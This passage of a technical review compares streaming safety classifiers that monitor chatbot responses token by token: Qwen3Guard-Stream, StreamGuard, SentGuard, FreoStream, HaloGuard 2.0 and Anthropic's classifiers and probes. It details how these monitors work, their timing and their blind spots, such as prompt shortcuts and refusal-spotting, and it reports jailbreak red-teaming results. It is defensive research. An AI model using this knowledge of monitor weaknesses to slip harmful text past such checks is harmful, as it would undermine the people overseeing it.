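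Unfinished text explains only part of the gap. On average, the streaming version scores 2.5 points lower on English and Chinese responses and 0.9 points lower on English and Chinese prompts, which both versions read in full. So perhaps a third of the loss on responses comes from replacing a written verdict with a small classifier. This estimate is rough because prompts and responses are different tasks, and the pattern is less clear in other languages.

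The loss also varies by benchmark. In strict mode, the 8B model drops 0.7 points on BeaverTails but 4.6 on XSTest, which has many harmless responses that share vocabulary with dangerous requests. A guard that must decide before a sentence ends would probably have the most trouble with these.

### Measuring the delay

To measure how quickly the streaming version reacts, human annotators marked the earliest unsafe sentence in 813 harmful responses. The guard's first flag fell inside that sentence in about 86% of cases. In a test on 569 responses that included the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, the guard detected the harm within the first 128 tokens about 66.8% of the time.

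The 86% figure is less impressive than it looks. Kavumba and colleagues point out that the marked sentence is the first sentence of the response in 91% of the examples. A guard that flagged every response at its first word would therefore have scored 91%. The test cannot penalise such a guard because all 813 responses are harmful.

*Run One, Get Two* (2026) deals with this by fixing the false alarm rate before comparing monitors on the same 813 responses. At a 5% false alarm rate, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected 84.7% of the harmful responses with a median delay of 7 tokens. At 1%, the median delay rose to 17 tokens, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to let more harmful text through before the monitor stops a response.

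The same experiments suggest that labels marking where harm begins improve speed more than detection. ToRA, a monitor the paper proposes that needs less compute, caught 83.6% of the harmful responses at the 5% limit, with a median delay of 5 tokens. A pilot version trained without these labels from a teacher model caught 85.0%, with a median delay of 25 tokens. The pilot was a single training run, so the small difference in detection means little, but the difference in delay is large.

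### Boundary detection and forecasting

Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to detect a boundary: has this text already become unsafe? Kavumba and colleagues trained their guard, StreamGuard, to forecast instead: how harmful is this text likely to be once it is finished? Its training target for a prefix is an expected value:

V(x, y) = E[ J(x, y + c) ]

Here x is the user's prompt, y is the response so far, c is a possible continuation, and J is a judge that scores the completed response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Nobody can average over every possible continuation, so Kavumba and colleagues estimate the value by sampling M of them:

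V ≈ (1/M) × [ J(x, y + c₁) + … + J(x, y + c_M) ]

Suppose a user asks how burglars get past door locks, and the reply so far explains only that most locks contain a row of spring-loaded pins. A language model writes ten continuations. Three give working instructions for a break-in, and seven explain how to choose a better lock. The judge scores the harmful ones 1 and the others 0, so the forecasting target is 3/10 = 0.3. The boundary label is 0, because nothing harmful has appeared yet. Copying the label of the finished response would give 1 if the actual reply became harmful and 0 if it did not.

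StreamGuard flags a prefix when its score exceeds 0.5 for two tokens in a row, so a score of 0.3 would not stop the reply. If the next few words raised the share of harmful continuations to eight in ten, the target score would be 0.8, and StreamGuard should intervene even if no instruction had appeared, while a boundary guard should still wait.

Kavumba and colleagues draw 16 continuations per prefix, four from each of two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models, and score them with an 8B Qwen3Guard in strict mode. The final token gets the response's actual label. Because the targets are tied to stretches of text rather than one model's tokens, the researchers could reuse targets made for Llama to train Gemma and Qwen guards.

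The forecast depends on which models write the continuations. A guard built using only continuations from Llama 3 8B stopped 93.8% of harmful responses on time, compared with 85.9% for one built using only continuations from Qwen2.5 7B. This matters in deployment because the guard predicts what those models would write next, and the chatbot it monitors may be more or less likely than they are to turn a risky opening into a refusal.

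### Results against the boundary guard

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode. The table shows average F1 over six response benchmarks, then the shares of the 813 harmful responses that were flagged by the end of the marked sentence, flagged later, or never flagged, and finally the false positive rate on XSTest. All figures are percentages.

| Guard | F1 | On time | Late | Missed | False positive rate |
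|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| StreamGuard on Qwen3, 0.6B | 79.4 | 92.3 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| StreamGuard on Llama 3, 1B | 80.2 | 92.9 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 81.0 | 91.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| StreamGuard on Llama 3, 3B | 81.0 | 92.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 80.4 | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard on Llama 3, 8B | 81.9 | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

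StreamGuard misses fewer harmful responses at every size, and its F1 is equal or higher. The first two rows are the most informative because both guards use a Qwen3 model of the same size. In those rows, forecasting halves the misses with almost no change in false positives. The guards' training data also differ, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The best StreamGuard still scores 1.7 points of F1 below the 8B generative Qwen3Guard reading finished responses.

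### Does forecasting punish harmless text?

A forecasting guard can stop a response that would have been harmless to the end. If 80% of the continuations of an opening are harmful, a perfectly trained StreamGuard would also cut off the harmless 20%, which a boundary guard with perfect judgement would let through.

The false positive rates don't show a consistent penalty. StreamGuard's rate is slightly lower than the boundary guard's at 8B, about the same at 0.6B, and higher when its 3B model is compared with Qwen's 4B. Differences of about a point are weak evidence, for two reasons. XSTest has only 368 harmless responses, so the 1.1-point difference in the last case amounts to about four of them. The baseline figures are also inconsistent, because strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags and so cannot have fewer false positives, yet Kavumba and colleagues report 4.6% for the 8B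 Qwen guard in strict mode and 5.4% in loose mode.

Their experiments with other targets are better evidence, since they changed only the way of combining the 16 scores:

| Target for each prefix | On time | Missed | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful continuation | 95.1 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 79.0 |
| Mean of all continuations | 92.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 81.9 |
| Least harmful continuation | 82.5 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 80.9 |

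In the lock example, these targets would be 1, 0.3 and 0. Training on the worst case makes the guard stop harmful responses sooner, but it also raises false positives by half, so the objection is correct about the direction of the effect. With the mean as the target, the false positive rate on this benchmark is only 0.4 points higher than with the most lenient version, which misses far more harm.

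XSTest selects for alarming vocabulary, however, so it may not be the hardest test of forecasting. The hardest cases would be openings that usually lead to harm but happen not to. Ordinary traffic is easier than either. The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives the 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream an average false positive rate of 0.12% or less on five sets of nominally harmless data, even in strict mode. Kavumba and colleagues report no comparable figure for StreamGuard.

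### Checking at punctuation marks

Scoring every token gives the earliest possible warning, but many of the verdicts come mid-phrase. The guard in *SentGuard*, by researchers at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, runs only at punctuation marks. The paper calls the pieces between them sentences, but the software also cuts at commas, and a piece averages about 10 tokens. At each cut, the guard takes the prompt and the response so far and outputs safe, uncertain or unsafe. In the main tests, uncertain counts as unsafe.

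The researchers trained the guard in two stages, which they call coarse-to-fine. It first learned from about 7,000 complete conversations, then from a mixture of those and 49,000 partial ones. In the second stage, the loss on partial conversations counts four times as much as the loss on complete ones. The partial examples are concentrated around the point where harm begins. From each harmful response, they took up to two prefixes that end before the first unsafe sentence, labelled safe, and up to three that end just after it begins, labelled unsafe along with the full response. From each harmless response, they took one early prefix and the full text.

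Adding the partial conversations made detection much faster. The share of harmful responses caught within two pieces rose from 61.3% to 88.7% on WildGuardTest and from 66.9% to 89.8% on StreamSafe, the researchers' own test set. They argue that a lower threshold doesn't fully explain the improvement, because it persists at later prefixes. But a lower threshold could also raise detection at every prefix. Ruling that out would require false positive rates for both versions, which the comparison doesn't include.

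On the four benchmarks from outside the project, SentGuard caught an average of 90.7% of harmful responses within two pieces, compared with 77.8% for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. Their false positive rates were close, at 8.1% and 8.5% respectively, so SentGuard seems to react earlier without flagging more harmless text.

SentGuard loses little performance on finished responses. Its average F1 over all five benchmarks is 88.7, just above 88.5 for Qwen3Guard and 88.3 for WildGuard, an older full-text guard. That lead depends on the StreamSafe benchmark, and SentGuard was trained on StreamSafe's training set. On the other four benchmarks it averages 86.2, about half a point below Qwen3Guard.

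### What the checks add to the user's wait

One SentGuard check takes 36 milliseconds (ms), and the average response in the test has 160 tokens in 16 pieces. A single check at the end adds 36 ms, while pausing the chatbot to check every piece adds 16 × 36 = 576 ms. SentGuard instead holds each piece in a buffer and checks it while the chatbot writes the next one. Only the final check adds to the total time, so checking every piece also adds 36 ms.

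This works as long as the chatbot takes longer to write a piece than the guard takes to check it. At 160 tokens per second, the chatbot writes ten tokens in 62.5 ms, which gives the guard enough time. At 320 tokens per second, it writes them in about 31 ms, so the guard falls behind and the added delay rises to about 100 ms. These figures come from replaying stored responses, so a busy server might behave differently.

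The 36 ms also refers to when the response finishes, not when it starts to appear. The user sees nothing until the guard has approved the first piece, which takes about 536 ms at 20 tokens per second, compared with 50 ms for the first token of an unmonitored response. The operator also has to run 16 checks instead of one.

A guard that scores every token has less time for each decision. The 8B StreamGuard needs 9.5 ms to score a token, and Llama 3 8B takes 9.8 ms to generate one on the same type of hardware, so the guard barely keeps up. The 70B model takes 99.2 ms per token, which gives the guard far more time.

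### The same guards on growing and finished text

The Qwen team timed the generative Qwen3Guard on growing responses, having it reread the text every 32 tokens, but did not report its accuracy. Kavumba and colleagues compared their streaming results with published scores for full-text guards. Among the papers on these purpose-built guards, only *SentGuard* tests the same guards on both finished and growing responses. It reports F1 for the finished responses, but detection speed and false positive rates for the growing ones.

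The two sets of results can still be compared, because a guard's F1 limits how many false alarms it can have raised. The maximum is 2 × P × (1/F1 − 1), where P is the number of harmful responses, and it occurs when the guard catches every harmful response. StreamSafe's test set has 517 harmful and 683 harmless responses. The generative Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 95.3% on the finished responses, so it can have flagged at most about 51 of the harmless ones, or 7.5%. When it read the same responses as they were written, it flagged 45.4% of the harmless ones. The table applies this calculation to other guards.

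| Guard | F1 on finished text | False positive rate on finished text, at most | False positive rate on growing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 95.3 | 7.5 | 45.4 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 95.4 | 7.3 | 45.2 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 91.8 | 13.5 | 59.4 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 91.0 | 15.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 95.8 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| SentGuard, 4B | 98.7 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

These results show the same pattern as the Korean experiment, this time in well-known guards that other organisations trained. Llama Guard 3, which improved on growing Korean text because it flagged so little, does worst here. The rates on StreamSafe may be so high because it includes the chatbot's reasoning, and a harmless response may discuss a dangerous request at length before declining it. The rates are lower on the other benchmarks, where the generative Qwen3Guard, for example, flagged between 5% and 20% of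 harmless growing responses.

GPT-5.5, the only prompted model in the table, shows no such jump on StreamSafe. But it isn't reliably better on unfinished text, since it flagged 29.3% of harmless responses on the Safe-RLHF benchmark.

Training for streaming prevented many false alarms but delayed some correct ones. On StreamSafe, the 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 12.6% of harmless responses, far fewer than the generative version of the same size on the same growing text. It caught 36.9% of harmful responses within two pieces, compared with 52.0% for the generative version.

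### Double-checking an alarm

StreamGuard predicts the rest of a response to raise alarms earlier, whereas *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does so to cancel alarms. When the 0.6B Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a token, a second copy of the model, fine-tuned to reason, summarizes what the rest of the response will probably cover and judges whether the whole response would be safe. The system blocks the response only if both models judge it unsafe. *PGuard* (2026) similarly uses a token-level classifier to score all traffic and sends only flagged content to a slower reasoning guard.

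To train the second model, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o predict the rest of responses that a Qwen guard had flagged, then discarded predictions that did not match what followed. They also retrained the token-level guard to better recognise disguised attacks. They tested the system on harmless responses to sensitive questions and on harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses. Each cell gives the percentage for GPT-4o first, then for DeepSeek-R1.

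| Guard | Harmless responses refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, finished text | 17.09 / 15.68 | 30.27 / 16.32 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 28.37 / 19.38 | 17.18 / 8.60 |
| FreoStream without reasoning about the future | 28.71 / 20.87 | 12.03 / 6.46 |
| FreoStream | 7.20 / 9.37 | 12.51 / 6.35 |

With GPT-4o, the double-check cut refusals of harmless responses by three quarters while letting through only half a percentage point more attacks. It can only cancel alarms, which cannot make the system block more attacks, so the slight fall in successful attacks with DeepSeek-R1 must be noise, perhaps from GPT-5's grading. The table also shows that Qwen3Guard-Stream, a boundary guard, blocked more than a quarter of GPT-4o's harmless responses even though it does no forecasting.

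FreoStream does better on both measures than the generative Qwen3Guard of the same size, even though that guard reads the finished response. This doesn't show that a predicted ending is more useful than the real one, because the generative guard gives its verdict without reasoning first and lacks FreoStream's extra training on jailbreaks and sensitive questions. Some of that training material shares sources with the tests, including two of the four jailbreak methods and one of the four collections of harmless questions. But refusals also fell on the other three collections, from 14.9% to 1.5% on one of them with GPT-4o, so the benefit extends beyond the shared sources.

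The second check delays the stop, because the chatbot keeps writing while the second model reasons, for up to 1,024 tokens. Wang and colleagues found that total running time stays close to that of the original streaming guard, but they did not measure how much harmful text reaches the user before the second verdict. An operator could hold the text back during the check, but users would then wait whenever the first guard raised an alarm, including a false one.

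## When an early verdict comes from the prompt and not the response

Most streaming guards receive the user's prompt along with the response. In most safety datasets, a harmful response answers a harmful prompt and is harmful from its opening words. A guard trained on such data could learn to judge the prompt, flag the response at its first token and appear to detect harm early. This could explain how Streaming Content Monitor stops harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average.

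An early stop based only on the prompt gives an operator little benefit, because a prompt filter could have made the same decision before the chatbot wrote anything. A guard on responses is useful mainly when the prompt alone doesn't show whether the response will be harmful.

### Two responses to one prompt

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another agrees and starts listing steps.

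Three simple monitors would treat these responses differently. A prompt-only monitor flags every response to a harmful-sounding prompt. A refusal-spotting monitor flags every response to such a prompt unless it opens with a refusal. A content monitor flags a response only once it contains usable instructions. The refusal is enough to identify the prompt-only monitor, which flags it by mistake. But the refusal-spotting monitor classifies both responses correctly, so identifying it requires testing other kinds of response to the same prompt.

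| Response | Prompt-only monitor | Refusal-spotting monitor | Content monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Flags wrongly | Passes | Passes |
| Gives the steps at once | Flags at the first token | Flags after a few words | Flags when the steps begin |
| Explains how passwords protect a network, without giving steps | Flags wrongly | Flags wrongly | Passes |
| Refuses, then gives the steps anyway | Flags before any harm | Misses | Flags when the steps begin |

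The timing test on 813 harmful responses cannot expose the prompt-only monitor, because Kavumba and colleagues would count it as on time in every case. For the same responses, *Run One, Get Two* also reports a stricter measure, which counts a first flag only if it falls inside the harmful passage. With a 5% limit on false alarms, Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 77.1% on this measure, compared with 84.7% when a flag anywhere counts. Even the stricter measure would rarely expose a prompt-only monitor, because so many of these responses are harmful from their first sentence.

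Training data can also lead monitors to rely on spotting refusals. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, are labelled harmless.

Testing a guard with the response hidden can reveal a prompt shortcut, but it cannot rule out refusal-spotting, which needs both the prompt and the first few words of the response. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) make the general point in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that high accuracy on part of the input proves that a dataset has a shortcut, but low accuracy doesn't prove that it has none. In the dataset of sentence pairs they studied, some examples counted as hard because a model could not solve them from one sentence. Adding trivial patterns from the other sentence let the model solve 15% of them.

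### How HaloGuard 2.0 learned to judge the prompt

Lenin and colleagues found the shortcut in their guard, HaloGuard 2.0, after the first of its two training phases. The data for that phase contains 144,721 unsafe responses, and only 3,122 of them (2.2%) have any safe text before the harm. The models that wrote the rest tended to start complying immediately. When harm begins at the first token, HaloGuard's onset labels give every token the same label as the whole response.

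The prompt alone doesn't determine the label in this data, since at least 45% of the responses to harmful prompts are safe. But many of these are probably refusals, which a guard can recognise from a few words.

To test the guard, Lenin and colleagues wrote two responses to each of 332 prompts. One turns harmful partway through, and its twin stays safe throughout. The guard's verdicts after the first phase were:

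| Responses flagged | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful one (correct) | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither | 134 | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0 | 0% |

The guard gave the same verdict to both responses in 286 of the 332 pairs, which suggests that it was judging the prompt. Its timing also suggests this, because the median first flag on the harmful responses came 40 tokens before the harm began. But the guard must have learned something from the responses, since it was right in all 46 pairs where its two verdicts differed. Lenin and colleagues make a weaker argument that the guard was judging the prompt. They argue that a guard that read the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards, and this one never did, but a perfect guard would never get a pair backwards either.

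False alarms on public benchmarks showed a similar pattern. An intermediate version of the guard raised 37.4% of its false alarms within the first three tokens of the response. At the first token, the score was 0.59 for harmless responses that the guard later flagged and 0.24 for those it passed. A single token contains almost no information about the response, so nearly all of this difference must come from the prompt.

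### Building the corrective responses

For the second phase, Lenin and colleagues built a corrective set of 106,043 responses, 18% of the 584,575 total. They started from the guard's mistakes, such as flagging a response because of its prompt or because of innocent uses of words like "coke" and "shoot", and failing to flag responses that refuse and then comply. They removed cases where the benchmark label was wrong or followed a different policy, and used the remaining mistakes as seeds for new responses.

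Every safe response in the set is paired with an unsafe response to the same prompt, with similar vocabulary and length. An earlier attempt relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe.

The same language model also writes both responses in each pair. In an early version of the set, different models wrote the safe and unsafe responses, and accuracy on the 332 test pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think the guard had partly learned to tell the two models apart, a shortcut that can raise scores on matched pairs without making the guard better at judging safety.

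About half of the unsafe responses (51.2%) begin with safe text, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal. The language model writes this opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the exact point where the harmful text starts is known. A guard might learn to detect where the two pieces meet, but Lenin and colleagues do not test this. A second model checks the labels of both twins before a pair enters the set.

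Suppose an unsafe response has 200 tokens and turns harmful at token 80. Tokens 1 to 79 are labelled 0 and tokens 80 to 200 are labelled 1. Tokens 64 to 96, those within 16 of the onset, count three times as much as the others in training. Every token of the safe twin is labelled 0. The first token of both responses is therefore labelled safe despite the alarming prompt, and a guard that scored it high would be penalised both times. To fit the later labels, the guard has to use the text in which the responses differ.

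### What the second phase changed

Lenin and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the guard on the corrective set, then averaged its weights with the original's to make the released model. Average F1 on the six benchmarks rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and false alarms fell by 38%. The changes on three benchmarks show where the improvement came from. All figures are percentages, before and after the second phase.

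| Benchmark | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 68.0 → 85.4 | 14.1 → 5.4 | 14.1 → 6.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 58.9 → 71.9 | 14.1 → 4.9 | 28.7 → 30.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 74.1 → 83.5 | 27.7 → 27.0 | 23.9 → 7.9 |

More than 80% of the responses in XSTest and WildGuardTest are safe, and many of them answer alarming prompts. A guard that judges the prompt instead of the response should therefore raise many false alarms on these benchmarks. With the corrective data, the false positive rate fell by more than 60% on both. It hardly changed on Aegis 2.0, so the corrective data did not remove every source of false alarms.

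Some of the improvement may be specific to these benchmarks, because Lenin and colleagues took some of their seeds from the guard's errors on the benchmarks. They blocked exact copies of test items and screened for near-copies. They also chose the decision thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half, which gave an average F1 of 83.3%. But this checks only the thresholds, not how much the guard gained from practice on the kinds of mistake these benchmarks contain.

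Lenin and colleagues report no matched-pair score for the released model, but results from an earlier round of the second phase suggest that averaging brought back part of the shortcut. In that round, the corrective model alone had a recall of 72.6% on responses that turn harmful partway through, compared with 47.6% for an averaged model, but its F1 on the benchmarks was 76.3% instead of 81.0%. The researchers attribute the lower F1 to compressed scores, which make it harder for a single threshold to separate harmful from harmless responses. The benchmarks may also reward some reliance on the prompt.

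### Withholding the response from five classifiers

Mishra and colleagues measured how well classifiers can judge whether a response is harmful from the prompt alone and from growing shares of the response. They collected answers to about 6,000 prompts from seven open models, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled each of the 41,944 answers by whether it complied with a malicious request. Only 3.66% of the answers did, although 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious. Models often responded differently to the same prompt. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 did so from all seven.

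They fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with full responses, then tested them with the response withheld, cut short or complete. Their main measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve as the threshold varies. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random scores would give about 0.036, the share of harmful responses in the test set. The table gives results for the prompt alone, then with the full response. Each F1 result uses a threshold chosen for that type of input.

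| Classifier | AUPRC | F1 | Share of full AUPRC reached from the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 → 0.683 | 0.528 → 0.695 | 65% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 → 0.646 | 0.543 → 0.675 | 71% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 → 0.685 | 0.536 → 0.655 | 55% |
| LAYA | 0.510 → 0.706 | 0.538 → 0.654 | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 → 0.885 | 0.132 → 0.807 | 6% |

With the first 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response AUPRC, and they improved little after that. Four of the five made most of this gain within the first 10%. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a third of a response contains most of the safety signal.

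For every classifier except Llama Guard, much of that signal was available before the response began. LAYA reached 72% of its full AUPRC from the prompt alone, so the whole response added the remaining 28%. Reaching 85–95% after the first third of the response therefore means that this third supplied between about half and four fifths of the response's contribution, which is substantial but less than the headline suggests. Llama Guard is the clearest case of early information coming from the response itself. Its AUPRC rose from about 0.05 with the prompt alone to 0.78 after 30% of the response and 0.885 at the end.

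The counts in the dataset also show how well a monitor could score without reading responses. Suppose it knew which prompts draw harmful answers from at least two of the seven models, and flagged all seven answers to each of those prompts. It would catch 1,376 of the 1,535 harmful answers with a precision of 56%, for an F1 of 0.69. No rule that treats all seven answers to a prompt alike could score above about 0.75. Only Llama Guard, at 0.807, clearly exceeds this limit. The other four monitors may well use the response, but a monitor could reach their final scores without it.

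Mishra and colleagues caution that they did not train any classifier on prompts alone. A classifier trained on complete prompt-response pairs may do badly without a response just because the input is unfamiliar. This almost certainly affects Llama Guard, which scored 0.05 on prompts alone. The other classifiers scored 0.38–0.51 on the same prompts, so the prompts must contain information that Llama Guard failed to use. Its score may rise at short prefixes partly because it has a response to read at all. A classifier trained on prompts alone would give a fairer and probably higher baseline, so less of the rise would be attributed to the early tokens.

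The experiment may also underestimate how well classifiers can perform on short prefixes. None of the classifiers was trained on unfinished responses, and the tests on progressively longer prefixes used the threshold chosen for complete responses. The choice of threshold affects precision, recall and F1, but not AUPRC.

### When a small share of a response is enough

Li and colleagues' dataset allows a similar check on Streaming Content Monitor. They report that 12,677 of its 12,837 harmful responses follow harmful prompts, but so do 6,091 of its 16,245 harmless ones. Flagging every response to a harmful prompt would catch nearly all the harmful responses, with a false positive rate of 37%. The 7B version of Streaming Content Monitor has a false positive rate of 2.3%, so it cannot be judging only the prompt.

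The monitor could still be reaching the right verdict early by detecting that the chatbot has not refused. The harmless responses to harmful prompts average 163 words, compared with 416 for the harmful ones, which would fit if many of the harmless ones are refusals. The 18% figure shows that early verdicts were usually correct on this dataset. Whether they would be correct for a harmless answer that doesn't refuse, or for a harmful one that opens with a refusal, depends on how the monitor reached them.

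The benchmark in *SingProbe Technical Report* includes cases that separate these explanations better: refusals of harmful prompts, safe openings with safe continuations, and long safe openings before the harm. On Li and colleagues' dataset, the 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream distinguishes harmful from harmless tokens with an AUC of 0.955. On the harder benchmark, that AUC falls to 0.868, while the AUC for whole responses falls only from 0.993 to 0.962. The guard still recognises most harmful responses but locates the harm less reliably.

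Forecasting guards complicate the comparison because the prompt is legitimate evidence about what a chatbot will write next. The Ant Group researchers tested whether their probe's score at the end of a safe opening predicts later harm. They had a model continue each of 500 prompts with safe openings eight times. The share of harmful continuations rose from about 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 43% in the highest. Since the openings were safe, the probe was not reacting to harm already in the text. But the prompts differed too, so a probe that only recognised risky prompts could produce the same trend.

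A second experiment used only 16 prompts and openings, each chosen because it led to both safe and harmful continuations. The researchers sampled 24 continuations of 64 tokens from each, scored them, and let the model continue. Discarding the highest-scoring half reduced the share of harmful outcomes from about 76% to 53%, while discarding half at random made almost no difference. With so many continuations of each opening, the prompt is a much less likely explanation for the drop. However, the probe had read 64 more tokens by then, and some of them may already have been harmful.

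## Anthropic's and Reflection AI's monitors: labels for whole exchanges and for chunks

HaloGuard 2.0 and Qwen3Guard-Stream use labels on individual tokens to learn where harm begins. Anthropic's and Reflection AI's monitors also score every token as it appears, but they are trained on labels for larger units. Anthropic labels whole exchanges, while Reflection AI splits long agent sessions into chunks that each cover one request, action or explanation, and labels each chunk. Both developers use nearly the same formula to turn a passage's label into scores for its individual tokens.

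### Anthropic's first output classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2025, describes a system of two fine-tuned language models. An input classifier read the user's prompt, and an output classifier read the chatbot's response without the prompt. To produce training data, Anthropic wrote lists of forbidden and permitted topics, which it calls a constitution, and had a language model write prompts and responses for them. Each response therefore had a label for the whole text, but no label for where the harm began.

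The input classifier's instructions end with "The dialog was", and the model predicts whether "harmful" or "not harmful" comes next. The output classifier instead has a scoring head, a small added layer that produces a number after every token. Anthropic tried both designs for both classifiers, and predicting words was more accurate each time. The paper's text doesn't quantify the difference, but says it was larger for the input classifier. One likely reason for the higher accuracy is that the model learned to predict words in its original training, whereas a scoring head's weights have to be learned from scratch. Anthropic still chose the scoring head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler to implement.

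In training, the scoring head predicts from every prefix whether the complete response is harmful. At first, each token's own score counts as the prediction. Anthropic then gradually replaces it with the highest score so far:

p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the score of token t, as a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The highest score so far matters in use because an operator cannot reverse the decision to stop a response. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, since the classifier would learn only from the highest-scoring token.

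Anthropic also checked whether the classifier stopped responses soon enough. The whole system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 responses to attempted jailbreaks. For each response that the output classifier stopped, a language model judged whether the part a user would already have seen was harmful. It judged that part harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. The percentage must be higher among responses that the output classifier stopped, because the 10,000 attempts also include some that the input classifier blocked and some that neither classifier blocked.

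A software error also caused a delay during an early test with paid red-teamers (people who try to break a system's safeguards). Users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a problem. Because of this error, one participant seemed at first to have defeated the system completely.

### Why Anthropic's next classifier reads the prompt as well

A classifier given only the response can miss harm that depends on the prompt, and one given only the prompt has to predict what the chatbot will write. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone, then checks it again together with the response as the chatbot writes.

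For their exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues ran their input classifier on growing exchanges without special training. It worked well, unlike the full-text guards that raised many false alarms on unfinished responses. This may be because the 2025 input classifier's instructions already covered conversations with partial or truncated responses. The researchers did not compare it with a classifier trained specifically on growing exchanges, which might have been more accurate.

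A serious vulnerability was a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. These counts are so small that, if both systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a difference at least this favourable to the new system about a quarter of the time. Refusals on real traffic also fell, from 0.073% to 0.038%, so the lower vulnerability rate did not come from flagging more. The new classifier cost 50% more to run.

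### Averaging the scores

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, the simplest kind. It uses the activations from all the chatbot's layers to give each token a score z_t. A positive score means the exchange is more likely harmful than harmless. They estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

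Scores for single tokens are noisy, so training uses the average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If 15 tokens score −2 and the last scores +10, the average is (−30 + 10) / 16 = −1.25, even though the last token would look very harmful alone. Sixteen tokens that each score +1 average +1, so weak but steady evidence counts for more than one high score.

In use, the probe replaces this sliding window with a moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average and so requires storing one number instead of 16. The probe therefore runs with a slightly different kind of averaging from the one it trained with. Cunningham and colleagues did not try the moving average in training because the window already worked well.

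### The softmax-weighted loss

Averaging doesn't solve the main problem, which is that one label covers the whole exchange. If every token takes the label of its exchange and counts equally, the probe learns how often each opening leads to harm, which is the kind of forecast that Kavumba and colleagues want. Cunningham and colleagues want the probe to treat an opening as harmless until harm appears, so they weight the tokens unequally:

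L = Σ w_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

Here y is the exchange's label and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when a score strongly favors the wrong label. Each token's weight w_t grows with its score, and the weights add up to 1. A very low temperature τ puts almost all the weight on the highest-scoring token, and a very high one weights all tokens almost equally. Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1.

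The table works through five tokens with averaged scores of −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3.

| Token | Averaged score | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.005 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.258 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.701 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| All five, weighted | | | 0.11 | 2.71 |
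| All five, equal weights | | | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The fifth token gets 70% of the weight, and the last two together get 96%. If the exchange is harmful, the low scores at the start add almost nothing to the loss. With equal weights, the first two tokens would account for 86% of the loss, and training would push their scores up. If the exchange is harmless, the last two tokens account for 99% of the weighted loss, so training mainly pushes down the scores that would have caused a false alarm.

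The weights come from the probe's own scores. At the start of training, these scores are all similar, so the weights are nearly equal and the loss behaves like the ordinary one. It becomes selective only as the probe learns to tell tokens apart. The loss also doesn't require the high scores to fall on the harmful part of an exchange. A probe can get a small loss on a harmful exchange by scoring a few alarming words in the prompt very high and everything else low. Only harmless exchanges with similar words would train it not to do this.

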